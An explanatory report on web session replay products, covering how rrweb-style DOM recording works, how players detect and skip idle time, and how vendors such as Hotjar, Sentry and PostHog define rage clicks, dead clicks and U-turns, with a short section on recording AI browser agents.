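# Inactivity skipping and event markers in web session replay, and whether they suit recordings of AI agents

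## What does a session replay record, and why is it condensed?

A session replay is a reconstruction of one visit to a website or app that can be played back like a video. The viewer sees the page roughly as the visitor saw it, with the cursor moving, menus opening and text appearing in forms. Companies watch replays to find out why a customer gave up on an order, or what happened just before an error. But a full replay lasts as long as the visit did, and a busy site records far more visits than its staff could watch. To save viewers time, replay products skip or speed through idle periods, mark events on a timeline, and sort sessions by how much each one seems worth watching.

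Three of these products are the main examples here. Fullstory describes itself as a behavioural data platform and sells replay together with search, conversion funnels and debugging tools. Hotjar offers recordings alongside heatmaps and surveys. Contentsquare, a larger analytics company, bought Hotjar in 2021 and is now moving Hotjar's customers onto its own platform in phases. LogRocket is aimed more at engineers. Its player is laid out like a video player and shows network requests, console messages and performance data next to the picture of the page, according to LogRocket's *Session Replay*.

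The people who watch session replays work in product, design, development, marketing and customer support, and they have different needs. LogRocket's *Introduction* puts reproducing problems that users have reported first, then finding places where users struggle without complaining, then raising conversion, the share of visitors who buy or sign up. A support worker with a complaint often knows whose session to open and roughly what to look for. A designer looking for unreported problems knows neither and has to choose among thousands of recordings, so most of the shortening devices exist to help the designer.

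### From page to log and back

Mixpanel's *How does session replay work?* describes a replay as a reconstruction of the changes to the code behind a web page. It looks like a video of the visitor's screen but usually isn't one. The browser holds every page as a tree called the document object model, or DOM, in which each heading, button and piece of text is a node. When a menu opens, a script adds or alters nodes, and the browser redraws the screen to match. Anyone with the starting tree and a timed record of every later change can redraw the page as it was at any moment.

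The open-source library rrweb, short for "record and replay the web", shows how this works in practice. Its project page lists PostHog, Sentry, Pendo, Mixpanel, Datadog, Amplitude and New Relic among its users, and Mixpanel says that many modern replay products "owe their existence" to rrweb. Fullstory, Hotjar and LogRocket are not on the list, but *How does session replay work Part3*, by rrweb maintainer yz-yu, presents rrweb's design as an account of how products like Hotjar and LogRocket work.

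Recording begins with a full snapshot of the page. According to rrweb's notes on its snapshot package, the library walks through the DOM, gives every node an id, copies stylesheets into the snapshot where it can, and turns relative addresses into absolute ones, so that images and styles still load when a player rebuilds the page somewhere else. After that, the recorder stores only changes and input events. The browser's MutationObserver reports whenever a script adds, removes or alters a node, and other listeners catch input events, which are the visitor's actions, such as moving the mouse, clicking, scrolling and typing. Each change or input event becomes a small structured record with a numeric type, some data and a timestamp, as *What is rrweb?* (2025) describes. Commercial products add other data. For example, the analytics company PostHog also captures console logs and network requests,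 according to its *Session replay architecture*.

Suppose a visitor opens a product page, clicks "Add to basket" after four seconds, and sees a "1" appear on the basket icon half a second later. The visitor then reads the small print for three minutes without touching the mouse, and scrolls down. The log of this visit holds one large snapshot, some mouse movement, a click on a numbered node, a change of text in another node, and a scroll. If nothing on the page moves by itself, the three minutes of reading take up no space in the log. They appear only as a gap between two timestamps, but a player running at normal speed still takes three minutes to play through it.

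To play the session back, as yz-yu describes it, the player builds the first snapshot immediately and then applies each change at its scheduled time. A browser's ordinary timer can fire late when the page is busy, so rrweb uses one that keeps recalibrating against the screen's refresh, which keeps most changes within a frame of their scheduled time. The fast-forward function uses the same timer. If the viewer drags the progress bar to minute twelve, the player applies all the earlier changes at once and continues from there at normal speed. This makes it easy to jump around in a replay, provided the log is complete. Each change builds on the state left by the previous ones, so the records must all arrive and stay in order. Amplitude's *Rebuilding session replay's delivery layer to be lighter on your page* describes this as harder than it sounds, since a visitor can close the page at any time.

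For the same reason, a site cannot just discard the beginning of a log and keep the end. It can instead ask the recorder to take a new full snapshot at intervals. According to rrweb's guide, if the recorder takes one every 200 events, a site that wants the events leading up to an error will get between the last 200 and the last 400.

The rebuilt page can differ from what the visitor saw. A script cannot make the browser treat an element as if a mouse were hovering over it, so the player imitates the effect by copying the relevant styles. By default, rrweb masks passwords and leaves out canvas elements (areas that a script paints directly, common in maps and games) and frames from other sites. A site owner can also block any element, which then appears in the replay as an empty box of the same size. rrweb's change log for version 2.0.0 lists support for recording frames from other sites, text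 selection, and changes in media playback speed, so the gaps are narrowing.

In return, the method produces small recordings. Datadog's *Session Replay* puts the expected network load at under 100 kilobytes a minute, so a half-hour visit would produce less than three megabytes. Researchers have adopted the method for the same reason. In *TEC*, Zhang and Liu (2026) used rrweb to record 41,229 pages as 46 people searched the web for answers to 58 questions. They chose it because it gives a faithful replay and needs much less storage than screenshots. When recordings are this small, a company has few reasons to be selective about what it records, so viewers have to choose what to watch.

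### Where a session ends

A browser tab can stay open for days, so a recorder needs a rule for when one visit ends and the next begins. In Fullstory, a session starts when the visitor arrives and ends after 30 minutes of inactivity or 24 hours of active capture. Fullstory measures inactivity across all the pages the visitor has open. A visitor who returns to an open page after 31 minutes of inactivity starts a new session partway through that page view.

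Other products have similar rules. According to LogRocket's *What Defines a Session?*, a session ends after 30 minutes without mouse movement, clicks or scrolls, or once the visitor has been away from the site for more than two minutes. PostHog's *Sessions* describes the same two limits as Fullstory's, and customers can change the idle limit.

The half-hour figure comes from web analytics and is older than any of these products. Halfaker, Keyes and colleagues (2014), in *User Session Identification Based on Strong Regularities in Inter-activity Time*, trace it to a 1995 paper by Catledge and Pitkow, who found a mean of 9.3 minutes between users' actions and added 1.5 standard deviations to get 25.5 minutes. Analysts later rounded this up. Researchers disagree about whether it is a good threshold. One group found 25.5 minutes no better than chance at separating one search task from the next,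 and another found that the choice of threshold made little difference. Halfaker and colleagues argue for about an hour. They plotted the time between a user's successive actions on a logarithmic scale and, in most of their datasets, found one hump for gaps within a visit and another for gaps between visits, with a valley at around an hour. The best dividing line still varied widely, from 14 minutes between games of League of Legends to 335 minutes between questions on the programming site Stack Overflow.

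For replay, the exact figure matters less than its rough size. The limit separates one visit from another, and a two-minute limit would split a slow reader's visit into several sessions. But any pause shorter than the limit stays in the session. Google's *How a web session is defined in Universal Analytics* gives the example of a man who goes to lunch halfway through a purchase and returns within the half hour. His session stays open, with 29 minutes on a single product page. In an extreme case, a visitor who clicked once every 29 minutes would produce a 24-hour Fullstory session with about fifty clicks.

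Ordinary reading, like a lunch break, can leave long gaps between page views. Halfaker and colleagues fitted a curve to desktop page views on Wikipedia and its sister sites. In that curve, the typical gap within a visit is about 45 seconds, but roughly one gap in six is longer than four and a half minutes. A reader may well scroll during that time, so a replay tool would not count all of it as inactive. Fullstory counts clicks, touches and scrolls as activity and marks a stretch without them as an inactive period, which the viewer can skip. rrweb's player has a similar option, with a default threshold of ten seconds.

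### How little anyone watches

The best figures on how long people watch these recordings come from PostHog's *Nobody watches their session replays*, which covers 7.65 million viewing sessions by its customers over the 90 days to about 12 August 2026. The median viewing session lasted 17 seconds, and two-thirds ended within 30 seconds. The recordings averaged 28 minutes, with a median near five, so a minority of very long recordings must raise the average. The median viewing session was about 1% as long as the average recording and 6% as long as the median one.

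Customers opened about 4.2 million of the roughly 2.5 billion web recordings they captured in the period, or one in 600. PostHog excluded another half a billion recordings from mobile apps and 52 million of zero length. About 128,000 people did all the viewing. The median viewer opened 12 replays in three months, while the most active opened 24,649. Among those who changed the playback speed, nearly one in five went straight to 8 or 16 times normal speed.

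The amount of footage helps explain why people give up. The median company in the study collected about 340 recordings in the 90 days. PostHog counts five minutes for each, which gives 28 hours of footage. That is probably too low, because five minutes is the median length and the total depends on the mean. If recordings at such a company also averaged 28 minutes, the total would be nearer 160 hours.

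PostHog sells Replay Vision, a product that reviews recordings automatically, and the study ends by recommending it. This is a reason for caution about PostHog's interpretation of the counts, but not about the counts themselves, which come from the company's own logs and are a poor advertisement for replay itself. A 17-second view may mean that the viewer got bored, but it may equally mean that the viewer jumped to the right moment, saw the error and closed the player. Replay products encourage such jumps. In LogRocket, clicking an entry in the event list moves the replay to that point, and in Datadog a colleague can share a link that opens at a particular second. Playback speed also matters, because 17 seconds at 8 times normal speed covers more than two minutes of the visit. PostHog does not separate viewers who found what they wanted from those who gave up, or report how much of the 28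 minutes was idle.

The unopened recordings are harder to discount, though many of them may have contained nothing worth seeing. Either way, a viewer watches a replay for a few seconds, so it matters a lot which seconds the player shows and which sessions are listed first.

### When an agent drives the browser

These techniques were developed for recordings of human visitors. An AI agent is a model that operates a browser or computer in a loop. In each round, called a step, it observes the page as a screenshot or as the text of the DOM, decides what to do next, and acts, for instance by clicking or typing. Zhang and Liu ran an agent on the same questions as their human participants; it controlled Chrome through the browser's developer tools and received the complete DOM and all page changes. Systems built to record agents tend to use the step as their unit. *Get Experience from Practice*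 (2025), which describes a way for agents to reuse earlier work, calls for recording the state of the environment at every step along with the sequence of actions. *UXAgent* (2025), a system in which agents stand in for people in usability tests, replays an agent's shopping session one step at a time and highlights the element it acted on.

An ordinary session recorder does not divide a session into steps. It would log an agent's clicks and scrolls in the same form as a person's, and the time the model spent deciding what to do would appear as a gap between two timestamps, just like three minutes a person spent reading the small print. Rules designed for human pauses and clicks may or may not lead a viewer to the moments that matter in an agent's session. That depends first on what the rules are, and they vary more between products than the common half-hour limit suggests.

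## How does a player decide that a stretch is idle, and what happens to it?

A player finds idle time by looking for gaps in the log. It needs a list of the events that count as activity and an inactivity threshold, the shortest gap between two such events that it treats as idle. Companies often publish only one of the two. Fullstory names events but gives no threshold for its player, while rrweb's guide gives a threshold but no list of events. Some players skip an idle stretch, some play it at high speed, some draw it smaller on the progress bar, and one recorder stops recording until the visitor does something again.

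### What counts as activity

Fullstory has the shortest list of actions that count as activity. It names clicks, touches and scrolls as "heuristics of user activity", or rules of thumb. A recorder cannot tell whether a visitor is paying attention, so Fullstory uses these easily recorded actions as a substitute. It offers them as examples, so typing may count too. Grafana Labs, which sells software for monitoring websites and servers, explicitly includes typing. According to its help page *View session replays*, its player fast-forwards any stretch without a user action such as a click, a scroll or typing.

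Neither company's list mentions mouse movement. Propel Commerce, whose replay tool records shoppers in online stores, counts it as activity. Its *Why does screen recording playback speed-up or fast-forward sometimes?* defines an inactive period as one with no mouse or keyboard input.

Counting mouse movement as activity can greatly change how much time a player marks as idle. Suppose a visitor spends forty seconds reading a returns policy that fits on one screen, occasionally moving the cursor down the margin. A player that counts only clicks, touches and scrolls will treat all forty seconds as idle. If it also counts mouse movement, each small movement restarts the idle timer, and with a ten-second threshold the player may find no idle time at all. This keeps some reading time from being skipped, but it also makes a visitor who fidgets with the mouse while talking to a colleague seem busy.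 The choice matters less on a phone, which has no cursor, and a visitor who reads there without scrolling will look idle under either rule.

Other companies give no list. Hotjar says only that viewers can skip the parts of a session where the user was inactive. Microsoft's *Inline Player*, the help page for the player in its analytics product Clarity, refers to "periods of inactivity on the page". That could mean periods when the visitor did nothing or periods when nothing on the page changed, which differ if the page updates itself.

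Grafana Labs has a second, longer list for its recorder. *How Session Replay works* says the recorder treats a visitor as inactive only if there is no pointer movement, clicking, scrolling, text input or resizing of the browser window. The company doesn't explain why the lists differ, but the recorder should be slower to treat a visitor as inactive, because a viewer can rewind if the player skips too much but can't recover a stretch that was never recorded.

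All these rules depend on the input the recorder logged, and a visitor can be busy without producing any. A site that uses rrweb can label a form field so that the recorder ignores what visitors type into it. By default, rrweb also leaves out frames from other sites unless the recording site turns on an option and gets rrweb loaded inside each frame. Microsoft says Clarity cannot capture such frames at all. Online shops often put the card form in a frame that belongs to a payment company, so a customer who spends a minute typing a card number there may look idle throughout.

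The opposite error is also possible, because scripts can fill in form fields. An rrweb option records whether the visitor or a script changed a field, but it is off by default. Without it, a script that completes an address can look like a visitor typing.

The published lists contain only things that visitors do. There is a good practical reason to leave out changes that the page makes by itself. In a question about rrweb, reposted in Lightrun's *Throttling/pausing of Mutation Events*, a developer describes a site whose image carousel, a panel that rotates through pictures on a timer, produces dozens of change records every second without any user action. If page changes counted as activity, the player would find no idle time on that site even if the visitor left it open over lunch. But a rule that ignores the carousel will also ignore an error message, a new price or a reply from a support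 agent in a chat window.

### What happens to an idle stretch

Hotjar lets the viewer decide at each pause. The recording plays at normal speed, and a Skip Inactivity button appears in the toolbar when it reaches an inactive part. The viewer can press the button to jump past the stretch or, if they think something may still happen, let it play or raise the speed to at most four times normal. The viewer has to make this decision at every pause, but no stretch is skipped unless they choose to skip it. In Microsoft's Clarity, the viewer chooses once, with a checkbox in the video settings. While it is checked, the player skips every period of inactivity.

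Fast-forwarding keeps the stretch in the replay but plays it much faster. Grafana Labs and rrweb offer this, and Propel Commerce's tool does it by default. Propel Commerce's *Why is the replayer fast forwarding or skipping parts of the replay?* explains that normal speed returns when the shopper makes a movement. The player still draws changes on the page, so in principle the viewer can see them. Whether anyone can read them depends on the speed, which neither Grafana Labs nor Propel Commerce gives.

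Amplitude redesigned its progress bar in July 2024 because, it said, long gaps between the active parts had made replays hard to use. In an ordinary player, the length of the bar represents the length of the visit, so long pauses take up most of it. If a visitor was active for two minutes of a half-hour visit and the bar is 900 pixels wide, the active parts share 60 pixels, and moving the mouse by one pixel moves the replay by two seconds. The new bar condenses inactive periods "to a minimum". If they took up no room at all, the two active minutes would fill the bar and each second would get seven or eight pixels. But distance along the new bar doesn't correspond to time, so the viewer can't tell from the bar alone whether a visitor waited for twenty seconds or twenty minutes.

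The default setting can matter as much as the design, since many viewers never change it. Until May 2026, Amplitude's viewers had to set the control again whenever they opened a new replay. Amplitude then made the player save each person's choice and kept "Hide Inactivity" on for new users, who therefore see the condensed version first and have to know about the control to see the rest. In rrweb's replayer, skipping is off unless a developer turns it on.

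A player can also mark idle time without shortening it. Version 2.0.0 of rrweb's player added coloured sections for inactive periods to the progress bar, according to rrweb's release notes, and the default colour is light grey. LogRocket describes a timeline shaded by how active the visitor was. The viewer can then see how long a pause lasted before deciding whether to skip it.

In all of these designs the idle stretch stays in the log, so a viewer can go back and play it at normal speed. Grafana's recorder instead stops recording after a set period without activity. When the visitor next does something, it starts again and takes a fresh snapshot of the page, because it has missed any changes in between. It logs when it paused and resumed, so a viewer can find out that a stretch is missing but can't play it back. A site owner can change the length of the inactivity period or turn the feature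 off.

Grafana Labs says the pause is meant to reduce noise. But a motionless page adds almost nothing to a DOM log, so the pause saves space only when the page keeps changing by itself. For a carousel that produces 24 records a second, a five-minute pause would keep 7,200 useless records out of the log. On another site, the few records left out might show a form timing out or an error message appearing. Grafana's other monitoring tools may still capture some evidence of these events, because they collect network requests, console messages and errors separately and link them to the replay. The viewer might find a failed request there, but would have to guess what the visitor saw.

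### rrweb's rule, step by step

Of all these rules, rrweb's is the best documented. It works roughly as follows:

1. A developer sets the option `skipInactive` to true, or the viewer turns skipping on in the player.
2. As it plays each record, the player searches forward through the log for the next input event. It can do this because, as yz-yu explains, it receives the complete chain of records at the start.
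3. It compares the time until that event with `inactivePeriodThreshold`, which is 10,000 milliseconds by default. If the next input event is closer than that, playback continues at normal speed.
4. If the event is further away, the player raises its speed and sends out a `skip-start` signal that includes the new speed. A developer can use this signal to show the viewer a notice that the player is skipping.
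5. When the player reaches the input event, it returns to normal speed and sends out `skip-end`.

A player that looks ahead can detect a gap in advance and speed up immediately after the last input, whereas a simpler player would first have to play through ten seconds without input. If that last input was a click on "Pay", the fast-forward includes the site's response, which may be what the viewer most wants to see.

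rrweb's guide does not specify which records count as input for this purpose or how the player calculates the raised speed. The recording code gives some evidence about the input. In *rrweb-use*, the developer spiderT reproduces code from version 1.0.5 that logs changes to the page separately from mouse movements, scrolls, resizes and form input. A comment in the code describes any event other than a page change or a full snapshot as "user initiated". The term is loose, because those events include changes to style rules and canvas drawings, which a script can make without the visitor. The comment is also in the recorder's code, while the skipping rule is part of the player. Still, it suggests that rrweb's developers distinguish page changes from user actions.

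The `skip-start` signal includes the playback speed, which suggests that the speed varies from gap to gap. The calculations below assume that page changes do not count as activity, and that the player divides the length of the gap by five seconds to get the speed, up to a limit of 360 times normal. Under this formula, every gap of up to half an hour takes about five seconds to play. Only longer gaps would reach the limit, and most products would already have ended the session by then.

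Oddly, a nine-second pause takes nine seconds to watch because it is below the threshold, while an eleven-second pause takes about five. A more serious problem is that the playback speed depends on the length of the whole gap, so the same event on the page is shown for less time if the visitor stayed away longer. The table shows this for a message that stayed on the page for ten seconds.

| Length of the gap | Assumed speed | Time to play the gap | Time the message is visible |
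| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 seconds | 4× | 5 seconds | 2.5 seconds |
| 1 minute | 12× | 5 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 60× | 5 seconds | 0.17 seconds |
| 25 minutes | 300× | 5 seconds | 0.03 seconds |

The speed menu in rrweb's own player goes up to 8 times normal speed by default. With these numbers, the automatic skip is faster than that once a gap exceeds 40 seconds.

### A declined payment

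In a hypothetical twelve-minute visit to an online shop, a customer clicks "Pay" after four minutes and reaches for a phone to approve the purchase in a banking app. The shop's page shows a spinning wheel until the bank refuses the payment forty seconds later. The page displays "payment declined" for ten seconds, then returns to the payment form. The customer is still looking at the phone and doesn't touch the mouse or keyboard until minute nine, then sees the empty form and clicks "Pay" again.

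The log contains a 300-second gap between two input events, which the player gets through in five seconds at 60 times normal speed. The message appears two-thirds of a second after the skip begins and disappears a sixth of a second later, which is ten frames on a screen that refreshes sixty times a second. A viewer might notice a flicker but probably couldn't read the words. If the message had stayed up for less than a second during the visit, it might never have appeared in the replay, because each frame covers a full second of the visit and the player could add and remove the message between frames.

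If the visit has no other long gaps, skipping cuts the replay from twelve minutes to seven minutes and five seconds. But the viewer sees the customer click "Pay", then a short blur, then a second click on "Pay". The viewer could easily mistake this for impatience or a faulty button, when in fact the bank had refused the card.

In Hotjar's player, a viewer who presses the skip button early in the gap never sees the message. A viewer who plays the gap at four times normal speed sees the message for two and a half seconds, long enough to read it, but needs 75 seconds to get through the gap. In Grafana's system, the outcome depends first on the recorder's threshold. If the threshold is thirty seconds, recording has already stopped when the message appears, and the fresh snapshot at minute nine shows only the payment form. If it is one minute, the message is in the log, and the viewer's chance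 of reading it depends on the playback speed.

The rules fail here because they treat all time without input alike. The shop was waiting for the bank for the first forty seconds, and after that there was nothing left to wait for. Recast, which turns recorded browser activity into videos, distinguishes between these two kinds of time. Its *Speed Processing* describes four categories with separate default speeds. User actions play at normal speed, page loads and network waits at twice normal speed, and idle time at four times normal speed. If Recast counted the forty seconds as a network wait and the rest of the gap as idle, the whole gap would take 85 seconds to play, and the message would be visible for two and a half seconds. The viewer could then read the message, but the gap would take 80 seconds longer to watch than under the assumed rrweb rule.

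A player could also treat only some page changes as activity. In the carousel example from Lightrun, all the changes affect the style of elements already on the page, whereas a "payment declined" message adds new text. A DOM log records these as different kinds of change, so a player could return to normal speed for new text and ignore style changes. The viewer would then see the "payment declined" message at normal speed, but the player would be unable to skip anything on a page with a countdown clock, where the text changes every second. Timeline markers are another option, since they can show the viewer where something happened even if the player speeds past it.

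## What is marked on the timeline, and by what rules?

An event marker is a symbol or coloured line on the timeline showing when a given type of event happened. Some markers involve much more interpretation than others. A marker for a page visit repeats an entry in the log, whereas a marker for frustration depends on a rule about how annoyed people behave, which companies define very differently.

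### What the viewer sees

LogRocket's timeline shades activity on a scale from white to dark grey. Red lines mark errors and failed network requests, and purple lines mark switches between tabs. If the viewer opened the session from a search, a green icon highlights the event they searched for, so the highlighted moment depends on the search.

Hotjar's icons on the timeline can mark page visits, new tabs, clicks, text entry, window resizing, survey answers, rage clicks and U-turns (quick returns to the previous page), as well as events that the site's developers have chosen to send. Hovering over an icon shows its name. On some paid plans, the viewer can also go from a rage-click icon to other recordings with rage clicks on the same element of the same page, to check whether other visitors had the same problem.

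The monitoring company New Relic added markers to its player in June 2025. According to New Relic's *Enhanced session replay player* (2025), red markers show JavaScript errors, and orange ones show problems with Largest Contentful Paint, a measure of how long the main content takes to appear. A separate icon shows a poor Interaction to Next Paint, the delay between an input and the next change on the screen. When several problems share a timestamp, the player draws one numbered marker, and viewers can hover over it to see the list. Viewers can also filter the markers.

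In the replay player from Sentry, an error-monitoring company, red sections mark errors and pink ones mark visitor feedback. Rage clicks and dead clicks appear in a list of activity that scrolls along with the replay. The analytics product Heap uses red in its event list to highlight rage clicks, which supposedly show that a visitor is annoyed, while LogRocket, like Sentry, uses red for software faults.

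Page visits, clicks and tab switches are plain events, and their markers are accurate if the log is. Markers for errors, failed requests and slow pages are also factual, but they record technical faults that the visitor may not have noticed. Rage clicks, dead clicks, thrashed cursors and U-turns are inferences. The product matches the visitor's behaviour against a fixed rule, and the vendor has decided what that behaviour probably means. The timeline doesn't make this difference obvious. Hotjar shows rage clicks in the same row as page visits. Since November 2025, Mixpanel has stored rage clicks and dead clicks as ordinary events that customers can count in reports, according to its *Session Replay Frustration Signals* (2025).

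### How many clicks make a rage click?

Fullstory built the first commercial detector of rage clicks, according to PPC Land, a trade publication for online advertisers. The company dates the detector to 2015, although its trademark application for the phrase claims first use in February 2017. The detector relies only on clicks. Fullstory's *Rage Clicks, Error Clicks, Dead Clicks, and Thrashed Cursor* compares a rage click to punching the computer, but says the product can't detect someone slamming a mouse or pounding a keyboard.

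Most rage-click rules set a number of clicks, an area and a time limit. Some also require that the page failed to respond. The table compares ten products, including three not yet mentioned: Sprig, a user research tool; LaunchDarkly, which sells software for switching features on and off; and Conviva, an analytics company. Hotjar's *Use Cases for Filtering Recordings*, PostHog's *Autocapture*, Mixpanel's *What is Autocapture?* and Sentry's *Rage Click Issues* give the exact figures for those four products. Microsoft's wording comes from its *Semantic metrics*, and Conviva's rule comes from its *Rage Click (Beta)*.

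| Product | Clicks | Where | Time limit | Condition about the page |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Datadog | More than 3 | Same element | 1 second | None stated |
| Mixpanel | 4 | Within 30 pixels | 1 second | None stated |
| PostHog | 3 | Each within 30 pixels of the last | Each within 1 second of the last | None, but some controls are exempt |
| Sprig | 4 | A 60-pixel area | 2 seconds | None stated |
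| LaunchDarkly | 5 | Within 8 pixels | 2 seconds | None stated |
| Hotjar | 5 | Same element | 0.5 seconds | None stated |
| Conviva | 3 or more | Same clickable element | 2 seconds | No meaningful response |
| Sentry | 3 or more | Same button, input or link | 7 seconds | No page update or scroll |
| Fullstory | "Multiple" | Same area | "Rapidly" | None stated |
| Microsoft Clarity | "Multiple" | A clustered area | "Rapid succession" | None stated |

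Hotjar's rule is the hardest to meet. It requires five clicks in half a second, an average of an eighth of a second between clicks, which is probably faster than many annoyed people click. A visitor who clicks every three seconds can still meet Sentry's rule.

Small differences in how products measure time and distance also affect what counts as a rage click. Datadog uses a sliding window, so the four clicks can fall within any one-second period. PostHog instead limits the gap between one click and the next. Three clicks at 0, 0.9 and 1.8 seconds are a rage click in PostHog but not in Datadog, even with a fourth at 2.7 seconds. Products that count clicks on the same element allow them anywhere on a large button, while LaunchDarkly's eight-pixel limit allows little cursor movement.

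Customers can change the thresholds in PostHog, Mixpanel and LaunchDarkly, so two sites that use the same product may have different rules. Sentry's documentation is inconsistent about how many clicks count as a rage click. *Rage Click Issues* sets the minimum at three, while Sentry's guide to the list of replays sets it at five clicks on a dead element. PPC Land reports that Sentry launched the feature in 2023 with a minimum of five, so the higher number may be left over from then.

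Fullstory treats its precise definitions as proprietary, according to PPC Land, and no industry body has set a standard for any of these signals. A company that switches session replay products can therefore see its rage-click count rise or fall even if its visitors behave as before.

### Dead clicks, error clicks, thrashed cursors and U-turns

A single click can count as a dead click. According to PPC Land, detection usually relies on a timer that starts at the click. If the page has not changed when the timer runs out, the product marks the click as dead. Companies differ on how long to wait, which elements to watch and what counts as a change.

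The next table lists these rules and those for the other signals. Amplitude's rules come from *Error Clicks and Thrashed Cursor* (Graham, 2026), which announced both signals in May. One of the U-turn rules comes from *U-turns* (Dachev), a help page for Uxify, which also measures how visitors engage with a site.

| Signal | Product | Rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dead click | Mixpanel | Interactive element, no response within 0.5 seconds |
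| Dead click | Sprig | Page element, no page update, change of address or text selection within 3.5 seconds |
| Dead click | Sentry | Button, input or link, no page update or scroll within 7 seconds |
| Dead click | Fullstory | No change on the page within "a few seconds" |
| Dead click | Microsoft Clarity | No visual change or navigation in "a reasonable amount of time" |
| Dead click | Datadog | Static element, no action on the page |
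| Error click | Amplitude | Clickable element, console error or uncaught exception within 2 seconds |
| Error click | Fullstory | Click or tap right before a JavaScript or console error |
| Error click | Datadog | Click right before a JavaScript error |
| Thrashed cursor | Fullstory | Mouse moves erratically or in circles, desktop only |
| Thrashed cursor | Amplitude | Cursor moves rapidly and erratically |
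| U-turn | Hotjar | Visitor returns directly to a previous address within 7 seconds |
| U-turn | Uxify | Visitor stays 5 seconds or less, does nothing, and goes back |
| U-turn ("quick back") | Microsoft Clarity | Visitor returns before a time threshold for that page |

Suppose a visitor clicks "Search" and the results take two seconds to arrive, with no sign of progress. By default, Mixpanel marks the click as dead after half a second. Sprig and Sentry wait longer, so they treat it as an ordinary click. Mixpanel's marker is partly justified, because two seconds without feedback is poor design, but it may lead a developer to suspect a broken button when the cause is a slow server.

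A long timer can instead miss dead clicks, because any change to the page before it runs out, even an unrelated one, can make a click look successful. If a site has an image carousel that turns every five seconds and the detector accepts any DOM update, the carousel will move before Sentry's seven seconds are up, so a click on a broken button may never count as dead. A loading symbol that spins forever could have the same effect, because its appearance is a DOM update.

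The tools also differ in which elements they check for dead clicks. Sentry ignores clicks on text and pictures, while Clarity, according to PPC Land, doesn't limit detection to buttons and links, so a click on a decorative photograph can count as dead in Clarity but not in Sentry. This may partly explain why dead clicks are so common in Clarity's figures, which PPC Land took from a public benchmark covering sites in the United States and Japan. In the benchmark's home and garden category in 2026, 6.42% of sessions had a dead click, about twenty times the share that had a rage click (0.31%). Quick backs were even more common, at 9.63%.

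U-turns are common partly because people often have good reasons to turn back. A shopper who opens the delivery page, reads the price at the top and returns after four seconds has made a U-turn under Hotjar's rule, even though they found what they needed. The visit is also a U-turn under Uxify's rule, unless the shopper scrolls or clicks on the delivery page.

Neither Fullstory nor Amplitude gives a number for how erratic a thrashed cursor has to be, so outsiders can't test an example against the rule. Fullstory's *What is a thrashed cursor?* calls it a bad sign "with near certainty", but allows a small chance that the visitor has a broken mouse or a very slow connection. The signal doesn't exist on phones.

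Datadog generates frustration signals from mouse clicks, not keystrokes, so a visitor who moves to a broken button with the Tab key and presses Enter ten times produces no rage click.

### Two bursts of clicks

Two examples show the disagreements. In the first, a visitor wants to move a calendar from March to July and clicks "Next" four times in 0.9 seconds without moving the cursor. The button works, and each click brings up another month. In the second, a visitor fills in a form and clicks "Submit" at 0, 2.5 and 5 seconds. The button is broken, but the page doesn't change and no error occurs. The visitor waits a few more seconds, then gives up.

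This is how the eight rules with published numbers treat them:

| Product | Rage click on the working "Next"? | Rage click on the broken "Submit"? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Datadog | Yes | No, too few and too slow |
| Mixpanel | Yes | No, too few and too slow |
| Sprig | Yes | No, too few and too slow |
| PostHog | Not with the latest defaults | No, too slow |
| LaunchDarkly | No, too few | No, too few and too slow |
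| Hotjar | No, too few and too slow | No, too few and too slow |
| Conviva | No, the page responds | No, too slow |
| Sentry | No, the page responds | Yes |

Three products mark the working button, but only Sentry marks the broken one. Sentry's result depends on which of its two thresholds applies, because three clicks would not meet the five-click threshold. PostHog's result depends on the version, because the burst of clicks on "Next" meets its basic three-click rule and only a newer list of exempt controls prevents the marker. Fullstory would probably mark the "Next" button, judging by its own warning about such buttons. Clarity might too, but its description is too vague to be sure.

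This result arises because most of the rules measure click speed, and a person who knows that a button works can click it faster than a person who has to wait and see. Sentry instead counts repeated clicks that get no response, which is closer to what most people would call frustration. But if the visitor in the "Submit" example leaves straight after the third click, before the seven seconds have passed, Sentry may record nothing. Sentry's *Session Replay Troubleshooting for Browser JavaScript* acknowledges this and argues that it makes the rage clicks Sentry does report more valuable, because someone who clicks three times and still waits seven seconds is likely to be very frustrated. A visitor who leaves sooner may be just as frustrated.

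Dead clicks make up for some of the failures. Mixpanel would mark the clicks on "Submit" as dead after half a second, Sprig after three and a half seconds, and Fullstory after "a few seconds". PostHog would mark them if the customer had turned dead clicks on. Datadog's rule refers to static elements, and it isn't clear whether a broken button is one. In Mixpanel, a search for dead clicks would find the faulty form, while a search for rage clicks would bring up the calendar.

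### False positives and how to mute them

Several companies list ordinary behaviour that sets off their detectors. Fullstory says that "Next" and "Previous" buttons invite repeated clicks and can trigger its rage-click rule. Fullstory's *Prevent elements from being classified as Rage or Dead Clicks* gives the example of a calendar where those two buttons top the list of rage-clicked elements. Heap found that the two most rage-clicked elements in its own product were the "<" and ">" buttons of the date picker, which it said was no surprise.

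PostHog adds the plus and minus buttons that change a quantity, and clicks that select text. In many programs a double click selects a word and a triple click selects a paragraph, so someone copying a paragraph may click three times quickly in one place. In the tests for the monitoring company OpenObserve's code, three simultaneous clicks count as a rage click unless one of them selects text or scrolls the page.

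Dead-click detection can wrongly flag a button that does something outside the page. "Print" and "Download" buttons often leave the DOM unchanged, and Sentry says it has no reliable way to detect that a download or print job has started. A button that plays a sound can cause the same mistake. A Sentry developer reports false positives from download links in *Ignore rage/dead clicks from download links* (billyvg, 2023) and proposes ignoring elements whose labels contain "Download" or "Export". Two months later the developer added the fix to Sentry's own configuration but did not make it the default for customers.

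Drawing apps are likely to have both problems. A canvas is a single element, and painting on it doesn't change the DOM. Someone who dots in the leaves of a tree might click ten times in two seconds within a few pixels, which would satisfy most of the rules for rage clicks. A detector that monitors only the DOM would also register no response to any of them. Sentry's rule avoids this because it covers only buttons, inputs and links.

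The usual remedy is to mute the element. In Fullstory, an administrator can mute it in the settings, or a developer can add a label to the page's code. PostHog's latest version ignores next and previous buttons, quantity buttons and text fields unless the customer changes the list. Sentry has a setting for elements to ignore. Mouseflow's *How to Mute Click-Rage & Dead-Click Events* describes a similar control that also keeps false positives out of the product's friction score. Heap's staff created a separate event that leaves out clicks on "<" and ">".

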